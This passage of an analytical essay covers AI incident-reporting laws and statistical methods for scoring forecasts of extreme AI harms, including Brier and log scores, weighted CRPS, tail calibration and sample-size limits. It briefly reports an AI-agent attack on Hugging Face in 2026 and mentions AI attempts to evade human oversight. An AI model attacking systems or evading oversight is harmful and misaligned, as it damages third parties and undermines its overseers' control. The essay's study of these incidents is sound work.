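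State laws are starting to fill this gap. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the two main ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

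A short deadline makes little difference if the incident does not have to be reported. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI, but OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The same attack could therefore appear in European records and be missing from Californian ones, and a difference between the two totals would reflect differences in the law more than differences in AI. Even when an incident is reported, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

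GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Governments would try out legal protection for companies that report incidents, to encourage early and candid reports. A federal bill would also extend reporting, though less far, by requiring companies to report attempts by AI to evade human oversight.

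Even broad reporting duties for the largest developers would leave out many AI systems. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting on open models and agents as well, because publicly available models can already power a computer worm and anyone can run them without the developer's knowledge. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Rules that apply only to large developers don't require anyone who could notice a failure in one of these tools to report it.

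Complete reporting of incidents above a moderate level of harm would be more useful for estimating the tail than partial reporting of all incidents, because extreme value methods use only the largest losses. But if the level were too high, collecting enough incidents would take too long. If losses of at least $100 million occurred once every five years, collecting 30 of them would take 150 years. At α = 1.1, losses of at least $10 million would be about 13 times as frequent, so collecting 30 would take about 12 years.

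## How standard scores mislead on extreme outcomes

Complete incident records would also let people check forecasts of AI harm against what happened. But for rare events, the usual scores only separate good forecasters from bad ones over many cases, and for heavy-tailed losses, a single outcome can determine how forecasters rank.

### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, which makes the expected harm from the event look ten times too small. Their Brier penalties are:

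| Outcome | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% | Advantage of the 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −0.000099 |
| Event | 0.9801 | 0.998001 | 0.017901 |

The expected advantage of the correct forecast is

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

Under squared-error scoring, the expected penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. Confusing 0.1% with 1% is a tenfold error, but its penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% has a penalty of 0.01, more than 120 times as large.

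Such a small advantage is easily lost in chance variation. On each question the difference takes one of two values that are 0.018 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.00179. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.00179/√n. The advantage reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000

The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The correct forecaster gains log(0.01/0.001), or 2.303, if the event happens and loses 0.00905 if it does not. The expected advantage is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so

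n = (2 × 0.230 / 0.0141)² ≈ 1,100

Either number is far more than the 400 or so questions in the IARPA tournament. The calculation also assumes the questions are independent. If they came in groups of ten that always had the same answer, say because all ten depended on the same AI model, the Brier score would require about 20,000 questions.

In a contest of 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that no event happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% wins under both scores. With 200 questions, the chance that this forecaster wins falls to 13% under the logarithmic score but rises to 40% under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, if only one event happens, the better forecaster gains less on that question than they lose on the other 199.

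*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that forecasters who always predict no change may do well until a catastrophe comes. If a pandemic has a 2% chance each year, the chance of none in 34 years is about 50%. If none occurs, a forecaster who said 0% every year would have a perfect Brier score, better than that of a forecaster who correctly said 2%.

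Most of the AI disasters that forecasters have been asked about have not happened so far. Metaculus (2023) forecasters gave a 1% chance that an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance of an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure before July 2026. Neither happened. Assuming the two questions were independent, the chance that neither event would happen was 95% if the forecasts were right and 99.5% if they were ten times too high, so the results barely help to show which is true.

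### When one loss decides the ranking

When the forecast is of an amount, the penalty itself can be heavy-tailed. Under squared error, the penalty for forecasting x when the loss is y is (x − y)². For large losses this is close to y², and the average of y² is infinite when the tail index α is 2 or less. Every forecast then has an infinite expected penalty. The average penalty in a real record is finite, but it depends mostly on the largest loss.

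Take the Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.1. One forecaster reports its mean, 11, and another its median, 1.9. On a loss of y, the second forecaster's squared error is larger by

(1.9 − y)² − (11 − y)² = 18.2y − 117.4

The forecast of 11 therefore wins only if the losses in the record average more than about 6.5. Most records of 100 losses average less than that, so the forecaster who reports the true mean, 11, usually scores worse. In a record of 100 losses that averages 5.1, the forecaster who said 1.9 leads by about 2,500 points. If the next loss is 1,000, the forecaster who said 11 gains about 18,000 points and takes the lead.

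The CRPS grows in proportion to the loss instead of its square, so it tolerates heavier tails. If losses really follow the distribution G, the expected penalty for a forecast F is

∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The first part is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives, and the second is the penalty added by the forecaster's own errors. The first part equals half the average distance between two independent losses, which follows from the alternative formula for the CRPS in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025). When α is 1 or less, that average is infinite, so every forecaster's expected CRPS is infinite.

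If α is between ½ and 1, organisers can still compare two Pareto forecasts on the same losses, because the infinite part of the expected CRPS cancels. It does not cancel when forecasters choose which questions to answer. Even at α = 1.1, where the expected CRPS is finite, a forecaster with the correct distribution receives a penalty of 0.49 on a median loss and 990 on a loss of 1,000, about 2,000 times as much.

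If a forecast has a Pareto tail with an exponent α of ½ or less, its CRPS is infinite whatever the outcome. Wheatley and colleagues' data on stolen records suggest an exponent of 0.35. A forecaster who used that exponent would therefore get an infinite penalty, while a rival with too thin a tail would get a finite one.

The logarithmic score is less erratic here. The correct distribution receives a penalty of 1.2 for the median loss and 14.4 for a loss of 1,000, and its expected penalty is finite for any α above zero. Scoring the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself also reduces the influence of the largest loss.

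### The forecaster's dilemma

People often look back at forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists sought out economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

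Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues use these examples in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to introduce a statistical problem. If people judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, the best strategy is always to predict disaster. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring and the Brier score counts only when it does, a forecaster who gives it probability p expects a penalty of 0.01 × (1 − p)², which is smallest at p = 1.

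The same thing happens with amounts. Suppose a judge multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the forecaster believes that losses have density g(y), the best density to report is

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

If the weight is 1 for losses above some level and 0 otherwise, this density assigns zero probability to smaller losses. The score is then improper.

To show how misleading this can be, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes. Each was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution, a standard bell curve. The extremist has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better:

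| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06, but only about a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecaster's central estimate averages about 0.69, which is 1.37 too low. The extremist's averages 3.19, which is only 1.13 too high. When most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the largest outcomes. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, which include most disasters.

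*Forecaster's Dilemma* finds the same problem in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. The simplest of its four models predicts each series from its own past, and another uses four economic series together. The other two are versions of these in which the relationships and the volatility change over time. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts of the current quarter, first over all quarters and then over only the roughly 10% with the lowest growth or highest inflation.

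| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, extremes only | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, extremes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Own past, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Four series | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Four series, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

The changing model based on a series' own past ranks first over all quarters, but it drops to second for growth and third for inflation when only extreme quarters count. The model that ranks first on extreme inflation is the worst over all quarters. In quarters of extreme inflation, all four models also seem to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

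Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this problem. A reviewer can collect every occasion on which someone gave a disaster at least a 10% chance and count how many of those disasters happened, because that test does not penalize honest forecasts.

### Weighting the score by region

Reviewers who care most about extremes can keep every case and change which parts of the forecast count. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by adding a weight inside the integral:

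twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The weight depends on the level x, not on the observed outcome, so the score stays proper. The simplest weight is w(x) = 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $500 million loss this year, and any other loss will be under $100 million. One forecaster says so, while an alarmist gives the large loss a 90% chance. With r at $100 million, only the $400 million between the threshold and the large loss counts, and the penalties in millions of dollars are:

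| Outcome | Correct forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $500 million | 0.95² × 400 = 361 | 0.1² × 400 = 4 |
| No large loss | 0.05² × 400 = 1 | 0.9² × 400 = 324 |
| Expected penalty | 19 | 308 |

A reviewer who looked only at disaster years would compare 361 with 4 and choose the alarmist. The weighted score also counts the quiet years, so it penalizes the alarmist for 19 false alarms in every 20 years.

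In the economic study, the time-varying model based on a series' own past again ranks first on this score for the current quarter, with 0.052 for low growth and 0.018 for high inflation.

An equivalent method is to raise every value below the threshold to the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS. *Beyond the record* (2026) does this for AI weather forecasts, using the local historical record as the threshold. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) applies it to short-range rain forecasts, because the score would otherwise depend mostly on differences between radar readings too weak to indicate rain.

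These weights work on forecasts that give a whole distribution. For single-number forecasts, Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since provided one by splitting a score such as squared error into separate parts for ordinary and extreme values.

Weighting does not make an infinite expected CRPS finite, since it keeps the region that causes the problem. The censored likelihood score, based on the logarithmic score, avoids this. With the same simple weight, it is

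−log f(y) if y ≥ r, and −log F(r) if y < r

where f is the forecast density and F(r) is the forecast probability of a loss below the threshold. All smaller losses count as the same outcome, while for larger ones the exact size matters.

This score can separate forecasters whom the Brier score treats as equal. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion, but one expects a Pareto tail with α = 1.1 beyond that level and the other expects α = 3. The first forecast implies more than seven times as much expected harm above $1 billion. With losses in billions of dollars, their penalties are:

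| Loss | Forecast with α = 1.1 | Forecast with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $1.1 billion | 4.71 | 3.89 |
| $10 billion | 9.35 | 12.72 |

### What the weighting costs

These two forecasters can be told apart only by the 1% of cases with losses above the threshold. If the true α is 1.1, the correct forecaster's expected advantage is about 0.007 per case, with a standard deviation of 0.19. It would take about 2,700 independent cases for that advantage to reach two standard errors, and about 27 of them would exceed $1 billion.

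When no loss in the record exceeds the threshold, a weighted score favours whoever gave large losses the smaller probability. Under the censored likelihood score, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.01 per case and one who said 0.1% gets 0.001, whatever the true chance was. Lerch and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. They compared a bell curve with a forecast halfway between the bell curve and the true distribution. Any proper score should favour the halfway forecast in the long run, but as they raised the threshold, tests using the weighted scores favoured it less often and the bell curve more often.

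They conclude that weighted scores generally offer little advantage in telling forecasters apart. The Neyman–Pearson lemma helps to explain why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities each forecast assigned to all the data, which is very nearly what the ordinary logarithmic score does. Discarding the detail below the threshold can then only lose information.

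*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when people care about only one region. A forecast can describe large losses well and small ones badly, and an unweighted score may lead users to reject it for errors that do not matter to them. For example, a model designed for catastrophes may give little information about minor incidents. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) mentions a comparison in which a weighted version of squared error showed that meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did.

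The two arguments apply to different situations, and reviewers can publish both scores. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the weighted score alone would not penalize a forecaster who is badly wrong about everything below the threshold. A reviewer should also state how many outcomes exceeded the threshold, because a ranking based on none or one of them is of very little use. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a proof that, even with unlimited data, a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution under any proper score.

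### Praise and blame after a single incident

Claims of foresight followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises the think tank ran in April and June 2025 about losing control of AI at a leading lab. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) presents the summer's incidents as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

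The attack should raise people's opinion of those who had considered one likely, but how much depends on their other predictions. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 20% chance and another 2%. On this event alone, the first has the better logarithmic score, 1.6 compared with 3.9 (lower is better). But if both had given the same probabilities to 19 other AI disasters that did not happen, their totals would be 5.8 and 4.3, so the second would be ahead. An exercise that did not state a probability cannot be included in this comparison, however realistic its scenario was.

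Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues more cautiously that benchmarks and expert assessments from before the attack already suggested the models could carry it out, although the details would have been hard to predict. Readers can check this because the evidence was public beforehand. But the evidence concerns what the models could do, and a forecast would also have needed a probability that they would do it.

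Being surprised is weak evidence of bad judgement. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), a member of the outside investigation, lists five initial beliefs that turned out to be wrong, including about the number of agents and their motives, and calls the incident far more severe than expected. But even someone who correctly gives many events a 1% chance will be surprised by about one in a hundred of them.

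The same caution applies to missed warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge whether its staff should have acted at the time, a reviewer would need to know how many similar signals had been false alarms and how much work it would have taken to investigate them all.

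Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics show why judging forecasters takes a longer record than one event. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000) that year. AI seems to have solved one in September, and Alexander criticises the forecasters for giving such a low chance. Todd recounts that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had predicted such progress in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy". Events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20, so this outcome alone does not show that 5% was too low, even though it makes Schmidt look like an excellent forecaster.

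Todd's wider comparison is better evidence, because it covers 18 months of questions, including some on which cautious forecasters were right. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and it passed that by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The misses probably share a cause, the faster AI progress after 2024, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors.

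Forecasters can also grade all their predictions together. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that they had helped write. Most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but measured quantities had advanced at only about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. If they had graded only the most dramatic predictions that came true, they would not have found that progress was slower than the scenario predicted.

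## Whether any score can detect a wrong forecast of extremes

Scoring every forecast with a proper score removes the reward for exaggeration, but a forecaster who is badly wrong about extremes may still score almost as well as one who is right. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that no proper score can rule this out, even with unlimited data. Statisticians have since proposed several ways around this limitation, but the most promising ones need many extreme events.

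### A wrong tail with almost no penalty

Let G be the true distribution of losses, and let S(P, G) be the average penalty for forecasting P. Suppose that another distribution, F, has a larger shape parameter ξ than G, and so a heavier tail. The theorem states that for any proper score and any ε > 0, however small, there is a forecast P that has the same ξ as F and satisfies

S(P, G) − S(G, G) ≤ ε

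The only conditions are that average penalties are finite and that forecasters may report mixtures of the distributions they are allowed to report.

To construct such a forecast, Brehmer and Strokorb mix a small share λ of F into the truth:

P = (1 − λ)G + λF

Far enough out, nearly all losses come from the heavier tail, so P has the shape parameter of F even if λ is one in a billion. The average penalty hardly changes, because

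S(P, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The bracket is the extra penalty for forecasting G when F is true. It doesn't depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. By propriety, reporting P scores at least as well as reporting G when P is true, and no better than reporting F when F is true. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 3, and a forecaster gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to a Pareto with α = 1.1.

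| Level | True chance of exceeding it | Forecast chance | Forecast expected harm above the level, compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 927 | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 137,000 | 47 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 million | 3,700 times |

The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.3, and the forecaster's distribution has an expected CRPS only 0.0000004 higher. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster's expected disadvantage is about 0.00001 per case, and it would take about 460,000 independent cases for that disadvantage to reach two standard errors.

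Missing a heavy tail that exists is the more dangerous error, and it is just as hard to detect. If outcomes follow the mixture but the forecaster reports only the α = 3 part, the expected CRPS rises by the same 0.0000004.

Under the theorem, a forecast with a wrong tail can still score badly. In this example, a forecaster who gave α = 1.1 for all losses would more than double their expected CRPS. But a good average score alone is no evidence that the far tail is right.

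### Quantities that a score can reward

Forecasters could instead be asked for the tail exponent α directly and scored on that number, but this works only if α is elicitable. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some score gives the correct value, and only that value, the lowest expected penalty (Fissler and Ziegel 2015, *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*). The mean is elicitable through squared error, and the median through absolute error.

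Expected shortfall, the average of the worst losses, is not elicitable on its own. Suppose hazard A always costs $100 million, while hazard B has a 5% chance of costing $200 million and otherwise costs nothing. The worst 10% of outcomes average $100 million for both hazards. If a coin toss decides which hazard a firm faces, the firm has a 2.5% chance of losing $200 million. The rest of the worst 10% are losses of $100 million, so the average is $125 million.

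Any score that makes $100 million the best answer for both A and B also makes it the best answer for the coin toss, because the expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of the expected penalties for A and B. But the correct answer for the coin toss is $125 million, so no score can make the correct answer the best one in all three cases.

The problem disappears if forecasters also report the loss that marks off the worst 10%, which banks call Value at Risk. It is $100 million for A and zero for B, so the two hazards no longer have the same correct answer. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that once this level is fixed, expected shortfall is an ordinary mean of the losses beyond it. For positive losses, one score that rewards honest reports of both numbers is

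S(v, e, y) = [v + (y − v)⁺/p]/e + log e

Here v is the reported Value at Risk, e the reported expected shortfall, y the loss and p the share of worst cases. The term (y − v)⁺ is the amount by which y exceeds v, or zero if y does not exceed v. The average of the bracket is lowest when v is correct, and it then equals the true expected shortfall. The whole expression is lowest when e also equals the true expected shortfall.

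*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes using such scores to test whether one risk model does better than another. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), reviewers can use them only to compare forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall together, not forecasts of expected shortfall alone. The method also requires a finite mean, so α must be above 1.

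No such addition helps with the tail exponent α. A score that worked for α would give the answer 3 a lower expected penalty than the answer 1.1 if all losses came from a distribution with α = 3, and a higher one if they all came from a distribution with α = 1.1. As the share of losses from the heavier-tailed distribution rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two expected penalties changes linearly, so they are equal at some share in between. At any smaller share, the answer 3 has the lower expected penalty. But the correct answer is 1.1 at every share above zero, so no score can work for α.

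Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of elicitable quantities determines the exponent α. They add that people often want α only to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall, and a score can reward accurate forecasts of those. But they warn that these scores may vary so much from case to case that realistic samples are too small to distinguish between forecasters.

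### Studying all the scores instead of their average

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) proved the negative result for the weighted CRPS, and Brehmer and Strokorb later extended it to every proper score. The 2019 paper, *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, also shows that forecasts with opposite errors can tie. By its formula, if the true α is 2.5, a forecaster who says 5 can have the same expected CRPS as one who says about 1.6. The true 1-in-1,000 loss is then 37, but the first forecaster puts it at 7.5 and the second at 170.

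Taillardat and colleagues propose looking at the distribution of individual CRPS values. For a very large loss y, the CRPS is close to y minus a number that depends only on the forecast. If a forecaster issues the same distribution every time, that number stays the same, so the largest scores have the same tail as the largest losses. If the forecasts use information about each case, the number varies and the scores follow a different distribution. The proposed index measures the size of this difference on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for more informative forecasts.

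The index is meaningful only for calibrated forecasts. In a simulation with a million cases, a forecaster who overestimated the average loss by half every time got the best index, and Taillardat and colleagues had to exclude this forecaster as uncalibrated. When they applied the index to forecasts of heavy rain in France, it gave better scores to methods that used extreme value theory. The index can therefore help a reviewer choose among forecasters they already trust, but it does not show whether those forecasters' tails are right.

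### Is the theorem a problem for scores or for data?

In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) question how much the negative result matters. They point out that no method can tell the two distributions apart if the number of observations times the mixed-in share is small. With a share of one in a thousand, about 90% of records of 100 losses contain nothing from the heavier part. Mixing in a tiny share of a suitable distribution can also produce any larger variance, yet people still use scores for ordinary forecasts. They argue that the only way to learn about the tail beyond the data is to assume that it is connected to the observed losses in the way extreme value theory describes.

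This is a good defence of scores for outcomes within the range of the data, such as the largest rainfall in a typical year. It is less reassuring for a loss 100 times the largest on record, because that forecast depends on the part of the distribution that no score has tested.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also address a practical problem with averaging scores. A fault at a cloud company might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while one at a small shop costs thousands. Because the CRPS is in dollars, the cloud company would almost entirely decide which forecaster ranks first. Their alternative, the scaled weighted CRPS, can be written as a penalty:

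A(y)/B + ½ log B

A(y) is the average distance between the outcome y and a random draw from the forecast, and B is the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Values below the threshold count as equal to it, as in the ordinary weighted CRPS. Multiplying all losses, forecasts and thresholds by 1,000 leaves A(y)/B unchanged and raises ½ log B by the same amount for every forecaster, so the differences between forecasters' scores do not change.

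In a simulation of two places, one with extremes twice as large as the other's, the ordinary weighted CRPS was more sensitive to errors at the place with larger extremes, while the scaled version treated the two about equally. In another simulation with 1,000 cases, an unweighted version of the scaled score was better than the CRPS at distinguishing a correct forecaster from one who exaggerated. The censored likelihood score is also insensitive to scale above the threshold. But the scaled CRPS and the censored likelihood score are both proper, so the negative result still applies to them. The scaled CRPS also can't be used for forecasts with an infinite mean.

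### Tail calibration

One score can miss a wrong tail, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen and colleagues, shows why looking for a bad result across a large set of scores doesn't help. Suppose that for every forecast with too heavy a tail, the set contains a score that gives it a clearly visible penalty. The theorem then implies that penalties within the set have no upper limit. For scores like the CRPS, where swapping forecast and truth leaves the extra penalty unchanged, the worst penalty would be unlimited for every forecast with too heavy a tail. A reviewer could tell that two such forecasters were both wrong, but not which was closer to the truth.

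Allen and colleagues therefore check forecasts directly, at a series of rising thresholds t. Each forecast i gives a probability F_i(t) that the outcome will be at most t. The occurrence ratio shows whether outcomes exceed t as often as forecast:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − F_i(t))

If 1,000 forecasts each give a 1% chance of a loss above $10 million, the expected number of such losses is ten. If 20 happen, the ratio of observed to expected losses is 2, and the forecast probabilities were half as high as they should have been.

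The severity ratio concerns how far outcomes go beyond t. For each outcome y_i above t, the reviewer calculates

z_i = (F_i(y_i) − F_i(t)) / (1 − F_i(t))

which is the probability, according to the forecast, that a loss already above t would be no larger than y_i. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So for every u between 0 and 1,

severity ratio at u = (number of outcomes above t with z_i ≤ u) / (number of outcomes above t)

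should be close to u. Suppose the forecast tail above $10 million has α = 3. Losses of $12 million, $20 million and $100 million then give z values of 0.42, 0.875 and 0.999. Too many values near 1 would mean that the forecast tail is too light.

A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity ratio approaches u as the threshold rises. Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who makes every large loss ten times too likely, but gets their relative sizes right, passes the severity check and fails the occurrence check. A forecaster who predicts the right number of large losses overall, but expects them in the wrong cases, can pass the occurrence check and fail the severity check.

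Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They compared a weather model's 51 simulations, a smoothed version of them, and two statistical corrections. One correction used a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail, and the other used the generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone judging by that score alone would have chosen it. But its tail was much too light, and it failed both checks at 10 and 15 millimetres by a wide margin, as did the raw and smoothed simulations.

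The extreme value version did much better, though not perfectly. A small p-value in the table is evidence against the forecasts:

| Threshold | Occurrence, p-value | Severity, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The tests probably overstate the evidence against this version because they treat all observations as independent, even though one storm can affect several stations on the same day. About 0.5% of past measurements exceeded 15 millimetres, the study's highest threshold. At that rate, the study had about 400 outcomes above the threshold, far more than most disaster records contain.

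The theorem does not apply to tail calibration, because tail calibration does not average a score over all cases, but it still needs data from the tail. In the Pareto example, a million cases would contain about 1,000 losses above 10, while the wrong forecast implies 1,078. That gap is little more than two standard deviations. The forecast's error is much larger above 100, but a million cases would contain only about one such loss.

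Passing the checks doesn't make a forecast informative either, since someone who always reports the long-run distribution of rainfall passes them. To find more informative forecasts, Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, for example by weather conditions, and preferring forecasts that stay calibrated as the groups get narrower. But there are already few extremes, and each group contains even fewer.

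### Scoring the ratios of the largest losses

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) return to scores but apply them to something else. Their method, in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, has four steps:

1. Sort the losses and choose a number k. The next largest loss after the top k becomes the threshold.
2. Divide each of the top k losses by the threshold.
3. Replace each forecast by the Pareto distribution that its tail approaches far out, and calculate its average score on the k ratios.
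4. Repeat for many values of k and rank the forecasts over a range where the order is stable.

With the logarithmic score, the average penalty for a forecast with exponent α is

−log α + (α + 1)·H

where H is the average logarithm of the ratios, which is the Hill estimate of ξ. The lowest penalty is at α = 1/H. In the earlier example with losses of 400, 150, 80 and 60 and a threshold of 50, H is 0.96. A forecast of α = 1.1 has a penalty of 1.92 and a forecast of α = 3 has one of 2.73.

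The third step defeats the mixing trick. A forecast with a tiny α = 1.1 component approaches a pure α = 1.1 tail far out, so the method scores it as if the whole tail had that exponent. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that the average score approaches its correct long-run value if k grows with the number of losses while the top k become an ever smaller share of the record, so that the threshold keeps moving further into the tail. A fixed threshold, as in ordinary weighted scores, gives no such guarantee.

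The method was tested on simulated losses with a true α of 1, against rival values of 1.25, 0.83 and 0.67. The losses came from two heavy-tailed distributions, the Fréchet and the Burr, and each simulation was repeated 100 times. With 1,000 losses, the method did not clearly favor the correct value. It did better with 10,000. With 100,000, it was right every time for the Fréchet distribution, but for the Burr it was reliable only when k was a small share of the sample. Letting the scale of losses vary by a factor of up to two did not change these conclusions.

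They then applied it to 1,340 US claims for injuries in car accidents, using at most the 335 largest. Tail exponents (α) of 1.25 and 1 scored almost equally well, and better than 0.77, 2 and 3.3. This rules out a light tail but leaves open the most important question, whether the expected harm is finite, as it is with α = 1.25, or infinite, as it is with α = 1. Claims without a lawyer had a lighter tail, with 2 as the best exponent, so the result for all claims mixes two different kinds of claim.

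The method does not measure how often large losses happen, because dividing by the threshold removes their size. Two forecasters with the same exponent get the same score even if one thinks a billion-dollar loss is ten times as likely as the other does. A reviewer would also need the occurrence ratio.

### How many large losses it takes

For exact Pareto tails, we can calculate how many large losses a reviewer needs. Let r be the rival's exponent divided by the true one. The correct forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic score reaches two standard errors when the number of independent losses above the threshold is

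k = 4 · [(r − 1)/(r − 1 − log r)]²

With a true α of 1.1, this gives:

| Rival's α | Rival's error in expected harm above the threshold | Large losses needed | All losses needed, if the top 5% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 times too low | 55 | 1,100 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 times too low | 185 | 3,700 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times too low | 2,200 | 44,000 |

The formula is consistent with Bladt and Øhlenschlæger's results. Telling α = 1 from α = 1.25 takes about 350 large losses, and their tests used at most 250 from each sample of 1,000 and 335 from the insurance data. A better score of the same ratios would probably not need many fewer losses, because in large samples the Hill estimator already has the smallest possible variance among simple averages of this kind.

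AI incidents offer far fewer large losses. The largest 5% of the 1,697 incidents in the AI Incident Database would be about 85. If all 85 had a known dollar loss, independent causes and the same kind of tail, they would be enough to tell 1.1 from 2 but not from 1.5. In practice, many have no published loss, and MIT gave only ten incidents its highest rating for direct financial harm. At about 500 new incidents a year, 25 of them large, it would take another four years to collect 185 large losses and about 85 years to collect 2,200.

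Those figures are optimistic, because deepfake fraud, car crashes and faulty software updates are unlikely to share one exponent, just as claims with and without a lawyer did not. A reviewer who split the record into five kinds of incident would need 185 large losses of each kind. Faster growth would supply more incidents, but new uses of AI could also change the tail before the reviewer had collected enough. If the chance that a loss becomes public depends on its size, the reviewer would also measure the wrong exponent.

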